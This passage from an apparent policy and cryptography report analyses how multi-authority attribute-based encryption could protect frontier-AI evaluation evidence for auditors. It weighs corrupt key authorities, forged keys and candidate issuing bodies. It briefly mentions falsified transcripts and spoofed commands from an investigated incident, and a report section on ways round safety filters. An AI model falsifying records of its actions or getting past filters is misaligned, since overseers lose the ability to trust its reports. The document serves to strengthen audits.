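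No policy can control when, where or why someone reads a file. Decryption runs on the auditor's own computer and doesn't check the date, so a key for March 2027 will still open a March 2027 file in 2035. A policy can require that an auditor be established in Britain, but not that the auditor read the file there. Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts that expire automatically. Attribute keys don't expire this way, though dated attributes can stop an old key from opening newer files.

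### Giving auditors different parts of a report

Charnock and colleagues also recommend "least privilege", which means limiting evaluators to the information their role requires. A developer can do this by splitting a report into parts, encrypting each part with its own file key, and encrypting each file key under its own policy. For example, a report on biology tests might go to a cleared biologist, a cleared security tester, and an uncleared governance reviewer, all working on audit 14.

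| Part of the report | Required in addition to "audit 14: member" | Biologist | Security tester | Governance reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores and methods | Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transcripts about pathogens | Biosecurity expertise and clearance | Yes | No | No |
| Ways round the safety filters | Security expertise and clearance | No | Yes | No |
| Records of the decision to release | Governance expertise | No | No | Yes |

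Adding "OR 'audit 14: lead'" to each policy would let the lead auditor read the whole report. All three members can download the same package, and each opens a different part of it.

Encrypting each transcript under its own policy takes little time or storage. Venema and colleagues estimated that, on an ordinary laptop processor, a single-authority scheme by Rouselakis and Waters takes about 17 milliseconds to encrypt under a ten-attribute policy and adds 2.35 kilobytes. At that rate, a developer could encrypt 1,300 transcripts separately in under half a minute, adding about three megabytes in total. Decentralised multi-authority schemes typically produce much larger ciphertexts, but even ten times as much extra data would be negligible compared with the size of the transcripts.

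Sorting the material takes more work, because someone has to read it closely enough to decide which rules apply. One transcript may describe a pathogen on one page and a way around a safety filter on the next. The developer then has to either split the transcript or encrypt all of it under both rules, which shuts out specialists who meet only one of them.

### Rules that exclude people

None of these policies contains NOT, because in standard schemes gaining an attribute never removes an auditor's access. A policy therefore has to express "not funded by a rival" as an attribute the auditor can hold a key for, such as "independent". The conflicts registrar checks the auditor's funding and issues the key if it finds no conflict.

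Ambrona and Gay (2023), in *Multi-Authority ABE for Non-Monotonic Access Structures*, use an audit to show why someone might want a real NOT in an access policy. A company has had its security department audited, and the department's staff should not read the result. The policy is therefore "reviewer AND 2022 AND NOT security department". Without NOT, every employee would need a separate key for each department they don't belong to, and more keys as departments were added. This matters less for frontier AI, because a registrar could easily issue "not funded by" keys for a dozen developers, though auditors would still need another key each time a new developer appeared.

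Schemes that support NOT again hide the secret as the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis. Suppose the registrar numbers the possible funders, and the rival is number 3. The encrypted file contains the line's height at position 3, and an auditor's key contains its height at the number of the auditor's own funder. If the line starts at 7 and rises by 2 at each step, the file gives a height of 13 at position 3. The key of an auditor funded by company 5 gives a height of 17 at position 5, and the auditor can use the two points to work out the line and recover the 7. An auditor funded by the rival can't recover it, because the key only repeats the point already in the file, and one point doesn't determine a line. For auditors with several funders, the scheme replaces the line with a curve that takes more points to determine. The real scheme also hides the heights in exponents and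 randomises them for each key.

*Attribute Based Encryption with Non Monotonic Access Structures* (Ostrovsky, Sahai and Waters, 2007) introduced this technique for a single authority. Ambrona and Gay extended it to several authorities, some of which may be corrupt. They report that an earlier multi-authority scheme with NOT (Okamoto and Takashima, 2013) had no proof of security against corrupt authorities. Ambrona and Gay's own proof is limited to attackers who choose their target policy and key requests before seeing any attribute key or the encrypted file.

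NOT also creates a loophole, because an auditor can sometimes open more files by using fewer keys. Suppose Ann has two funders, a charity and the rival. If the registrar issued a separate key for each, Ann could leave the rival's key unused and decrypt as someone funded only by the charity. Ambrona and Gay therefore assume that each authority gives each auditor a single key covering all the auditor's attributes under that authority.

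That assumption causes problems when facts change. Suppose Ann gets a key in March and takes the rival's money in April. With a positive attribute, monthly keys would solve the problem, because the registrar would refuse to issue "independent, April". They don't solve it with NOT, because Ann could combine her March and April keys, which both carry her identifier. She could use April's key to prove that she is registered for April, and March's key to satisfy "NOT funded by the rival, April", because March's key contains no April funders. The registrar could prevent this by publishing a new public key every month, in effect becoming a new authority each time.

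Venema and colleagues prefer a "labelled" NOT, which Okamoto and Takashima proposed. Under the policy "funding: NOT rival", only someone who holds a funding key with some other value can decrypt the evidence. An auditor without funders would get a key for "funding: none", while auditors who never registered their funding could not decrypt it. The policy is secure only if the registrar finds every funder an auditor has, which is the same investigation it would carry out before issuing a key for "independent".

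The positive attribute therefore seems better for audits. Venema also points out that people can prove they have something more easily than they can prove they lack it. Hard cases need judgement either way. For example, an auditor may own a very small share of a developer through an index fund, and the registrar has to decide whether that matters.

### What the policy reveals to outsiders

An encrypted file normally carries its access policy unencrypted, so that readers know which keys to use. Venema gives the example of messages locked for computer science students, which suggest that the sender is a professor in that department. A policy on evaluation evidence could reveal much more. If a developer stores files under "expertise: nerve agents AND clearance: UK, secret", anyone who sees the policy can guess what the developer tested. If such files appear a week before a release, an outsider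 may also guess that the tests found something.

Encryption schemes can hide access policies, but if the policies are completely hidden, auditors have to try decrypting every file to find out which ones they can open. The two schemes Venema describes that hide policies completely also restrict which policies a developer can write. Partial hiding is more practical because auditors can see only the parts of a policy that match their own attributes.

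A developer could also hide much of what its access policies reveal without a special scheme. It could use code names for attributes, such as "category 7", and tell only the authorities and auditors what they mean. Or it could put the encrypted files and their policies inside an outer encrypted package that any accredited auditor can open. Outsiders would then see only the word "accredited" and the size of the package.

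### Missing files and false records

The developer can leave out an embarrassing test or encrypt it under a policy that nobody satisfies. If policies are visible, auditors can at least notice one that is impossible to satisfy.

A signed commitment would let auditors detect later changes. When testing ends, the developer runs every file through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer lists the fingerprints alongside the policies, signs the list and deposits it with a third party. Auditors can check each file they open against the list and ask about any listed file they did not receive. However, they cannot use the list to detect a file that the developer left off it from the start.

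To find unlisted files, Brundage and colleagues suggest sampling logs at random, accounting for the developer's use of computing power, comparing public documents with private ones, and protecting or even paying whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without good reason, they recommend that auditors assume the worst, as financial auditors may do. They expect that a months-long audit that repeats some of the developer's tests would catch cherry-picked results, but not sustained concealment or an undisclosed training run. Reliably catching selective disclosure would require their highest level of assurance, with tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections. In January 2026, they thought this level might be possible by late 2027 if investment began soon.

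Encrypting a record does not make it true, as the falsified transcripts from OpenAI's July incident show. A separate machine that the model cannot access could record the commands that actually run and sign each entry as it arrives. This would expose spoofed commands and prevent later editing, but only for activity that passes through that machine.

### Copying, and access to the model

Encryption cannot stop the biologist and the security tester on audit 14 from copying what they decrypt and showing it to each other. Legal duties are the usual remedy. Brundage and colleagues list nondisclosure agreements, liability for breaches and professional sanctions. These should deter a firm that wants more audit work but would probably not deter a spy.

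Watermarks are small differences between copies that identify whose copy leaked. They are hard to combine with this kind of encryption because every reader decrypts the same text. To mark copies individually, the developer would have to prepare one for each named auditor or make auditors use software that adds the mark when it opens the file. Either way, the developer loses some of the convenience of encrypting once for everyone. Venema and colleagues mention "traitor tracing", which lets authorities identify users who share their access. It could help if an auditor passes on a key, but it does not mark the text. Neither watermarking nor traitor tracing works well against someone who paraphrases.

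Supervised reading is stricter. Charnock and colleagues describe on-site document rooms and escorts, which make large-scale copying difficult, though an auditor can still remember a dangerous detail. Document rooms also put one party back in control of access, because whoever runs the room can close it.

These access rules apply to stored files, but an auditor may need access to the model itself. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, reported in April that draft EU rules for evaluations listed access to model weights, hosting infrastructure and the state of the running system. File encryption provides none of these. A developer could encrypt a password for the model under an access policy, but would still control whether its server accepted the password.

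### Locking evidence for auditors nobody has chosen yet

The best argument for using MA-ABE in audits is that a developer can encrypt evidence for auditors who have not yet been appointed, and store it on servers it does not trust with the contents. Venema and colleagues compare this with a hospital that shares a patient's record with an employee of an insurance company. Under ordinary access control, the hospital's server must check with the insurer that the reader works there, so both organisations must be online when someone asks for the record. With attribute-based encryption, readers collect their keys once and then need only a copy of the encrypted file.

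If something went wrong during a test, the developer could immediately encrypt the logs under "audit 15: investigator AND clearance: UK, secret", before anyone had decided to investigate. It could leave copies with a regulator, a university and a commercial storage company, none of which could read them. If an authority appointed investigators six months later, they could open the logs without asking the developer. The developer could not reject an investigator it disliked, destroy the only copy, or choose which logs to hand over once it knew what the investigators were looking for. In the OpenAI investigation, by contrast, the company selected the transcripts after the event.

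The developer needs the authority's public key to encrypt the logs, so the authority must already exist by then. It doesn't need to have planned for audit 15, because any text can serve as an attribute in Rouselakis and Waters's scheme. But the developer gives up a good deal of control, because whoever can issue keys for "audit 15: investigator" helps decide who reads the logs, and the developer cannot recall copies it has already shared.

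## What can dishonest authorities read, alone or together?

In Lewko and Waters's scheme, an authority makes an attribute key with one short calculation on its own computer. Anyone who holds the accreditation body's master key can therefore make an "accredited" key for a person who never applied, or for an invented name. The forger does not have to alter a register, and no second party sees the key. The calculation uses no random numbers, so a forged key for Ann is identical to the one she would have received after a proper inspection.

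What someone can read by forging keys with an authority's master key depends on each file's policy and on which other keys they can get under the same identifier. This is true whether a thief has stolen the master key, an official is misusing it or a government has ordered its use.

### The security game

Cryptographers define what a scheme protects by describing a game between an attacker and a challenger, who plays the honest part of the system. Lewko and Waters's version goes as follows:

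1. The challenger runs the global setup. The attacker names the authorities it will corrupt, and the challenger creates keys for the honest ones and hands over their public keys.
2. The attacker asks the honest authorities for attribute keys under any identifiers it likes.
3. The attacker submits two messages and a policy, along with public keys for any corrupt authorities that the policy mentions. The challenger tosses a coin and encrypts one of the two messages under the policy.
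4. The attacker may ask for more attribute keys, and then guesses which message the challenger encrypted.

A blind guess is right half the time, so the attacker's advantage is the probability of a correct guess minus 1/2. The scheme is secure if no attacker with feasible computing power has more than a negligible advantage. The attacker writes both messages, so even if they are two versions of a transcript that differ by one word, the attacker can't tell which version the file contains if the scheme is secure.

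The attacker could win trivially by asking for keys that open the file, so the game needs a rule against that. Datta, Tomida and Vanjani write it compactly. Let 𝔸 be the collection of all attribute sets that satisfy the policy. Let S be the attributes that corrupt authorities control, and let S_GID be the attributes for which the attacker has obtained keys from honest authorities under the identifier GID. The rule is:

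S ∪ S_GID ∉ 𝔸, for every GID

The attributes that any single identity obtained honestly, combined with all those that corrupt authorities can forge, must not satisfy the policy. Lewko and Waters state the same rule in terms of the policy's matrix: no weighted sum of the rows for these attributes may equal (1, 0, ..., 0).

The rule applies to each identity separately, so colluders cannot combine attributes issued to different people. Suppose that Ann is only accredited, Ben is only cleared, and the conflicts registrar is corrupt. The registrar can forge "independent" keys for both of them. Together they then hold all three attributes that File 1 requires, but Ann still lacks "cleared" and Ben still lacks "accredited". Neither identity satisfies the policy, so the three of them cannot read the file.

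If some identity satisfies the policy, the forger makes the missing keys and decrypts the file in the ordinary way.

Earlier schemes offered weaker guarantees than Lewko and Waters's. Chase's is insecure if the central authority is corrupt, and Chase and Chow's is insecure if only one authority is honest, because the others then know all its secret seeds. In Lewko and Waters's scheme, one honest authority is enough to stop anyone who lacks that authority's attribute from reading File 1. Their security game also lets the attacker choose the corrupt authorities' public keys, whereas the challenger generates those keys in the two earlier games. Letting the attacker choose them is more realistic, since a rogue body could join the system with keys designed to cause harm.

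### How many authorities an attacker needs

The table applies the rule to the three example files. Each cell gives the smallest group of corrupt authorities that would let the reader open the file.

| Attributes the reader holds honestly | File 1: all three attributes | File 2: any two | File 3: "accredited" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All three authorities | Any two authorities | Accreditation body |
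| "Accredited" | Clearance office and registrar | Clearance office or registrar | None needed |
| "Cleared" | Accreditation body and registrar | Accreditation body or registrar | Accreditation body |
| "Accredited" and "cleared" | Registrar | None needed | None needed |
| "Cleared" and "independent" | Accreditation body | None needed | Accreditation body |

An outsider needs three corrupt authorities to read File 1, but an auditor who already holds two of the attributes needs only one.

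An attacker can exploit this by earning the easier attributes honestly. A spy might spend two years becoming an accredited auditor with no financial ties to the developer, and then need help only from someone inside the clearance office. A government that controls the clearance office could instead recruit an accredited, independent auditor or steal that auditor's keys. The number of people who hold all but one of the required attributes therefore matters as much as the number of authorities.

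The count also depends on how many authorities issue the attributes, not how many attributes the policy lists. If one body issued both "accredited" and "independent", File 1's policy would still list three attributes, but two corrupt authorities could give an outsider access to the file.

Adding an OR can weaken a policy a great deal. The biology test report in the previous section had a separate policy for each part, and adding "OR 'audit 14: lead'" to each let the lead auditor read everything. It would also let the authority that issues "audit 14: lead" read everything alone. That authority could make a lead auditor's key for an invented person and open the pathogen transcripts, even though the rest of the policy demands both expertise and clearance. If the added branch were "OR ('audit 14: lead' AND 'clearance: UK, secret')", an outsider would have to corrupt two authorities to use it,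 provided that different bodies issue the two attributes. A developer should check every branch of a policy, because an attacker will use the weakest one.

These counts apply to policies made from AND, OR and "at least t of n". Datta, Tomida and Vanjani also built a scheme whose policies can do arithmetic on attribute values, such as averaging several scores. Its proof does not hold if any authority named in the policy is corrupt. The scheme relies on each person having only one value for each attribute, but a corrupt authority can issue the same person keys for two values of one attribute. Dividing one key by the other produces a malformed key that may open files the person should not read.

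A proposed repair wraps the file in a second layer of encryption that requires a key from every authority named in the policy. The file is then secure if none of those authorities is corrupt, or if each identity lacks a key from at least one honest authority among them. However, the repair rules out policies that accept any two attributes out of three. For audits, it seems better to have the registrar do the arithmetic and issue the result as a label, such as "fees from developer: under 15%".

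### What the chances might look like

Suppose, for illustration, that each authority has a 5% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. An outsider can read File 1 if all three are corrupt, which has a probability of 0.05³, or 0.0125%. For File 2, at least two must be corrupt, which has a probability of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.725%.

Authorities can also fail to issue keys to people who qualify. The last row of the table gives the probability that an auditor who qualifies for all three attributes gets enough keys to open each file, assuming each authority has an independent 5% chance of failing this way.

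| | File 1 | File 2 | File 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider can read it | 0.0125% | 0.725% | 5% |
| Someone who is only "cleared" can read it | 0.25% | 9.75% | 5% |
| Someone "cleared" and "independent" can read it | 5% | Already entitled | 5% |
| A fully qualified auditor gets enough keys | 85.7% | 99.3% | 95% |

File 1's risk rises 400-fold, from 0.0125% to 5%, when the attacker is someone with two attributes instead of an outsider. It rises further, to 14.3%, if for each of the three authorities there is a dishonest auditor who lacks only that authority's attribute. Any corrupt authority then has a partner who can open the file, so the risk is the chance that at least one authority is corrupt. In that case, requiring a fourth attribute from a fourth authority might make the file less secure, if it created another group of auditors who lacked only one attribute.

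File 1 requires every attribute, and the last row shows that a qualified auditor fails to get into it about one time in seven. An authority might fail to issue a key because of a backlog or a broken computer, but a corrupt authority could also refuse to issue one in order to stop an audit. Any one of the three authorities can block access to File 1 this way, while blocking a fully qualified auditor from File 2 takes two of them.

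Outsiders are less likely to read File 2 than File 3, and qualified auditors are more likely to be able to read it. But this advantage disappears against people who already hold one attribute. Someone who holds only the clearance attribute can read File 2 if either of the other two authorities is corrupt, which has a 9.75% chance of happening.

The assumption of independence is the least believable part of this calculation. The authorities might buy the same key-management software or rent computers from the same company, and if they are in one country, the same government can put pressure on all of them. If there is an additional 1% chance that a shared flaw exposes all three master keys, an outsider's chance of reading File 1 rises from 0.0125% to just over 1%, about 80 times as high. Attackers also create links between authorities that otherwise have nothing in common, because a thief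 who has stolen two of the master keys has a strong reason to go after the third.

The thefts don't have to happen at the same time, either. A stolen master key keeps working on every file encrypted under the matching public key, and replacing it protects only files encrypted afterwards. If the 5% chance of corruption were per year, and the authorities kept the same master keys for ten years, each would have about a 40% chance of becoming corrupt at some point. An outsider who had kept a copy of File 1 would then have a 6.5% chance of being able to open it.

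### Checking identities

An honest authority can do as much damage as a corrupt one if it issues a key under the wrong global identifier. If Ann is accredited and independent, and the clearance office issues Ben's "cleared" key under Ann's identifier, Ben can give her the key and she can open File 1. The guarantee no longer applies because, in the security game, one identity has obtained all three attributes.

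Chase shows why authorities that never communicate need verified identifiers. Bob might ask one authority for a key while Alice asks another, or Bob might ask both. If applicants present only their attributes, the authorities can't tell these cases apart, so they can't issue keys that work together when Bob holds both but not when he and Alice hold one each.

Names make poor identifiers because they are not unique, so two auditors called Ann Smith could combine their keys. Lewko and Waters mention an earlier suggestion to use social security numbers. These are more distinctive, but employers and banks know them too, so reciting one is weak proof of identity.

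A cryptographic check would be stronger. Each auditor could keep a secret signing key, use the matching public key as an identifier, and sign a fresh message for every authority. This would stop Ben from impersonating Ann against her will, but Ann could still lend him her key. To prevent that, the authorities would probably have to inspect identity documents in person or require a signing device that checks its owner's fingerprint.

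If the authorities issue keys to firms instead of people, the scheme lets a firm's employees pool their attributes. A firm that employs one accredited person, one cleared person and one independent person could collect all three attributes under its own identifier, and anyone with access to its keys could read File 1. The clearance office would have to vet every employee who could reach those keys, or the "cleared" attribute would no longer reliably show that the person reading the file had been cleared.

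A shared identifier also lets colluding authorities combine their records into a full profile of everyone's attributes, as Chase and Chow point out. A corrupt clearance office could use such profiles to find auditors who were accredited and independent but not cleared, and so worth bribing. In Chase and Chow's protocol, auditors use pseudonyms and an authority computes a key for an identifier it never sees. They accept, however, that this can't protect privacy when an attribute depends on a public identity such as a name. Security vetting depends on the auditor's public identity, so the protocol would help little here.

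### Getting the right public keys

The developer encrypts evidence with the authorities' public keys, so it has to be sure that they are genuine. If an attacker persuades the developer to use a false public key for the accreditation body, the attacker holds the matching master key and can act as the accreditation body for any file encrypted with the false key. The attacker could read File 3 immediately.

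The security proofs do not cover a dishonest authority that passes off its public key as an honest authority's. In the security games, the attacker can supply public keys, even malformed ones, only for its own authorities. Lewko and Waters suggest treating an attribute as a combination of the authority's public key and a label. This keeps two bodies' versions of "accredited" separate, but the developer must still work out which public key belongs to which body.

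Accredited auditors might notice the substitution, since their genuine keys would not open the file. But an attacker who could intercept the file before it reached them could prevent this by decrypting File 3 and re-encrypting it with the genuine public key. In Lewko and Waters's scheme, the attacker could even hide the substitution in a longer policy by changing only one row. The false master key would let the attacker replace the mask on the "accredited" row of File 1 with one made with the genuine public key. Auditors would then open the file as usual.

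Ordinary precautions should make such a substitution difficult. Each authority could publish a fingerprint of its public key in several places, and the developer could confirm it by telephone or in person. These precautions are easier with a handful of well-known authorities than in a system that anyone can join.

### Attackers who choose their targets late

In Lewko and Waters's security game, the attacker must choose at the start which authorities to corrupt, which cryptographers call static corruption. A real attacker would be more likely to use adaptive corruption, reading the policy on an encrypted file to see which authorities matter and then targeting the least secure one. The game also fixes the list of authorities in advance, although in practice new ones may join for years.

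Datta, Komargodski and Waters, in *Fully Adaptive Decentralized Multi-Authority ABE* (2023), sort proofs by how much the attacker must decide in advance.

| Kind of proof | What the attacker must choose before seeing honest public keys | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Corrupt authorities, attribute keys and target policy | Rouselakis and Waters, 2015 |
| Selective | Corrupt authorities and target policy | One of Ambrona and Gay's schemes |
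| Adaptive | Corrupt authorities | Lewko and Waters, 2011 |
| Fully adaptive | Nothing | The schemes of 2023 and 2025 |

A standard way to turn a static proof into an adaptive one is to guess at random which authorities the attacker will corrupt. The proof works only if the guess is right, so if there are a million possible choices, the proven limit on the attacker becomes a million times weaker. Designers compensate with larger keys.

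Datta, Komargodski and Waters explain that this does not work for a fully decentralised scheme because the loss grows exponentially with the number of authorities a file's policy can mention. Ten authorities have 1,024 possible combinations of honest and corrupt, and thirty have more than a billion. The designers would therefore have to limit the number of authorities per file before choosing the key size, but a scheme that anyone can join is supposed to have no such limit.

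An audit system could easily work within a limit. Suppose it had 20 authorities and no policy named more than three. The proof would have to guess which of the authorities named in the policy stay honest. There are 1,350 groups of one, two or three authorities, so the guess would lose between 10 and 11 bits of security, out of the 128 bits that designers commonly aim for. Lewko and Waters's original proof, combined with this guess, would therefore probably be good enough. Fixing Rouselakis and Waters's proof the same way would lose more security, because it would also have to guess every attribute key that the attacker might obtain.

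The schemes of 2023 and 2025 avoid guessing by getting around an obstacle in the 2011 proof. That proof describes a simulator, a program that plays the challenger and hides a hard mathematical problem in the values it shows the attacker. If the attacker wins the game, the simulator can use the attacker's answer to solve the problem, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. In the last step, the simulator puts the problem's unknown numbers inside the honest authorities' master keys. It can still compute the public keys, but it doesn't know the master keys, so the proof fails if the attacker then corrupts one of those authorities and the simulator has to hand over its master key.

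Datta, Komargodski and Waters were the first to prove a scheme secure against attackers who can corrupt authorities at any time. They masked the file key with a public group element, h, that belongs to no authority. In the security proof, the simulator can place the hard problem in h, choose all the master keys itself and reveal any of them on request. Masking with h left unwanted terms in the decryption, so they added a second, parallel set of keys and shares to cancel them. The first set divides the secret s into shares, and the second divides −s. This makes keys and encrypted files larger.

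In their proof, every step that depends on which authorities are corrupt is information-theoretic, meaning that it holds however much computing power the attacker has. Because these steps don't rely on a hard problem, it doesn't matter when the attacker makes its choices. The later work kept this principle.

At the time, they believed the 2011 design could not be fixed, because its master keys are plain exponents and the usual proof technique works only on group elements. Two years later, Datta, Tomida and Vanjani fixed it. They kept a master key of two numbers, α and y, but borrowed the element h, replaced g^α with h^α in each auditor's key, and moved the shares of the secret out of the target group. Most of the new work was in the proof.

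The proof alters auditors' keys step by step, and each altered key reveals something about an extra, hidden part of the authority's master key. In simplified form, it reveals α + c·y, where c is a number tied to the auditor's identifier. Suppose α is 4 and y is 3. If Ann's c is 2 and Ben's is 5, their keys reveal 10 and 19, and the attacker can solve the two equations for α and y. In the 2011 proof, this happens as soon as an authority has issued keys to two people, and no hidden value is left to disguise the file.

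In the new proof, every identifier has the same c. If c is 2, every key reveals the same number, 10, however many keys the authority issues. The attacker can't tell whether α and y are 4 and 3, 6 and 2, or 0 and 5. The proof uses this uncertainty to replace the shares of the secret with random ones without the attacker noticing. It no longer needs to put a hard problem inside the master keys.

This result makes a fully adaptive scheme more practical than it was in 2023. Datta and colleagues posted it in September 2025 as a major revision of a paper for that year's Asiacrypt cryptography conference. The proof applies to the modified scheme, so software written for the 2011 version would still have only the static guarantee.

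### What the setup body could keep

Datta, Komargodski and Waters note that the global setup happens only once and that the setup body can then discard the random numbers it used. Outsiders cannot verify that every copy is gone, so they have to trust the setup body.

In both the 2011 scheme and the composite-order version of the 2025 scheme, the setup body must destroy three primes. The 2025 version has another secret that would be more immediately useful to a thief. If the setup body chose h by picking a number x and computing g^x, anyone who knew x could open every file.

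In the scheme's formulas, each authority's public key contains g^α. Raising it to the power x gives h^α, the part of an auditor's key that removes the mask from a share. Someone who knew x could compute h^α for every authority in a policy, unmask all the shares and recover the file key, without holding any attribute keys or corrupting anyone. The rule about S and S_GID would not prevent this, because the game assumes an honest setup.

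The setup body can avoid knowing x by computing h from an agreed public phrase, using a hash function that outputs group elements. Anyone can repeat the calculation to check it. In the prime-order version of the scheme, the corresponding numbers are public, and the proof still holds.

In Chase and Chow's scheme, the authorities create the public parameters through a joint protocol, so they don't have to trust a separate setup body. An audit system could do something similar and include developers in the setup. A developer that contributed its own random numbers and then destroyed them would have less reason to worry about what the other participants kept.

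## Which real bodies could issue the keys, and how independent are they?

No organisation seems to issue attribute keys for AI auditors, but some existing bodies do similar work and could take on the job. The table lists the attribute each body could competently vouch for, who funds or directs it, and what would happen if it refused to issue keys.

| Candidate | Attribute | Who funds or directs it | If it refused |
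|---|---|---|---|
| National accreditation body | "accredited" | Fees from the firms it accredits; government appoints it | New audit firms could not open files that require accreditation |
| Government vetting service | "clearance: UK, secret" | National government | No other body in that country could step in |
| US or UK testing institute | "expertise: biosecurity" | National government | Another institute or a university could vouch for the same skill |
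| EU AI Office | Appointment to an EU evaluation | European Commission | Its own experts could not open the files |
| Non-profit registry | "independent" | Donors or members | Another registry could take over |
| Developer | Appointment to a voluntary audit | Investors and customers | Every reader would be locked out |

If one body stops issuing keys, another can replace it only if the developer included that alternative in the policy when it encrypted the file, because the developer can't change the policy on copies it has already handed out. For example, if a file is locked under "expertise vouched for by the US institute OR by the UK institute", new auditors can still gain access when one of the two stops issuing keys.

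### Accrediting auditors

National accreditation bodies check organisations that do testing and certification. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service, for example, is a non-profit company that the British government appointed to this role. Bodies like it already accredit firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. That standard covers a company's procedures, so a firm could be good at checking them without knowing how to interpret a transcript of a biology test. Accreditation would show little about a firm's ability to audit frontier AI until someone wrote a standard for those audits.

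The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), U.S. House bill H.R. 9925, would create a federal licence for independent auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license them after finding that they were independent of the AI industry and had an adequate plan for assessing developers. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of any organisation that lost its independence. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in the past three years would have to hire a licensed organisation, which would report at least every six months. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the head of the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would report each year on how independent these organisations were.

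The bill is not law. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees that day. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no later action. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes an earlier draft, from June, that would have given the licensing job to the director of the government's AI testing centre.

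Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire a licensed organisation for these assessments takes effect up to a year after the first licence, so a refusal to license anyone would stop the assessments from ever becoming compulsory. A separate yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework would go ahead anyway because it doesn't need a licensed auditor.

If the Under Secretary also issued the "accredited" keys, the US government could forge one. It would often not need to, because the bill lets the Under Secretary and the Attorney General see the full assessment report and its supporting materials on request. A forged key would mainly let it read evidence the auditor had not relied on.

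### Government testing institutes

The US government's testing centre is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a part of the Commerce Department known until recently as CAISI. Its staff evaluate frontier models, so they should be able to judge whether an auditor has the skills to do the same, but the centre's independence is more doubtful.

In June, Trump administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A White House spokeswoman did not address the pause and said that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House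 and answer to two presidential advisers. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that by November the centre had no permanent head, and its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Most of this comes from unnamed officials, but the centre did stop publishing, and in August Congress started asking why. None of these reports alleges that the White House changed a test result. Still, anyone who can order the centre to stop publishing can probably order it to issue or withhold a key.

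The administration has also kept its testing rules secret. In August it finished a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only participating companies would see the details. Outsiders did not know which "trusted partners" would get early access to models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, quotes Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, as arguing that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". If CAISSI issued keys for a "trusted partner" attribute under an unpublished rule, nobody outside the framework could tell what the attribute meant or whether the centre had applied it fairly.

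The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's technology department, could vouch for the same skills, but it depends on developers for access to models. On 9 September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a Politico report from later that month that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company replied when Kelly asked for confirmation.

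These reports don't suggest that anyone pressured AISI itself, and it could issue expertise keys without access to the newest models. But if it went without that access for long, its idea of what an expert needs to know would go out of date.

Neither institute grants security clearances. Only a government's own vetting service can, so "cleared" is the hardest attribute to find a second issuer for.

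The European Union's AI Office, a department of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and the AI Office is the obvious body to certify those appointments. Developers may hesitate to rely on keys from an enforcer, because it could issue keys to its own investigators and read files without making a formal request. However, the Act already lets the Commission demand documents from developers. Developers could also require a second authority's attribute alongside the AI Office's.

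### Vouching for independence

No public register of AI auditors' conflicts of interest seems to exist. A non-profit or a professional association could run one, but two of this year's audit arrangements suggest that the organization would face hard decisions.

In September, Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first "embedded" evaluator, whose staff work inside Anthropic with roughly an employee's access. Each company plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years (Anthropic, 2026, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*). In the same document, Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic is paying for the work directly, although it says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is also the largest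 user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. When the two companies expanded their alliance in December 2025, Anthropic announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude (Anthropic, 2025).

Accenture would pass a test based on fees. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of the firm's revenue of roughly $70 billion. A registrar would therefore issue the attribute "fees from developer: under 15%". It might decide differently if it looked only at Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the evaluations, or if it counted Accenture's interest in selling Claude to clients. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a broader test, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. The registrar would then have to decide whether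 heavy use of Claude Code counts as operational dependence.

METR, which led the investigation at OpenAI in July, says it takes no money from frontier developers. In August it reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. But *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to a board member of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said the board appointment came after the investigation ended. A registrar would probably issue the "independent" key if it checked only for a financial stake, but might refuse if it counted family ties.

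Strict independence rules could leave few people to do the work. Companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, hopes engineers who used to work at the big AI companies will help staff the licensed auditors. A registrar could set a waiting period for them, though this would keep out the people with the most recent knowledge.

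A small registry would also have to protect its master key from professional thieves. The theft of that key would be much more serious than one METR disclosed from earlier this year, when attackers stole a key METR used to access public AI models. The attackers later probed METR's public systems, but METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

### The developer as an authority

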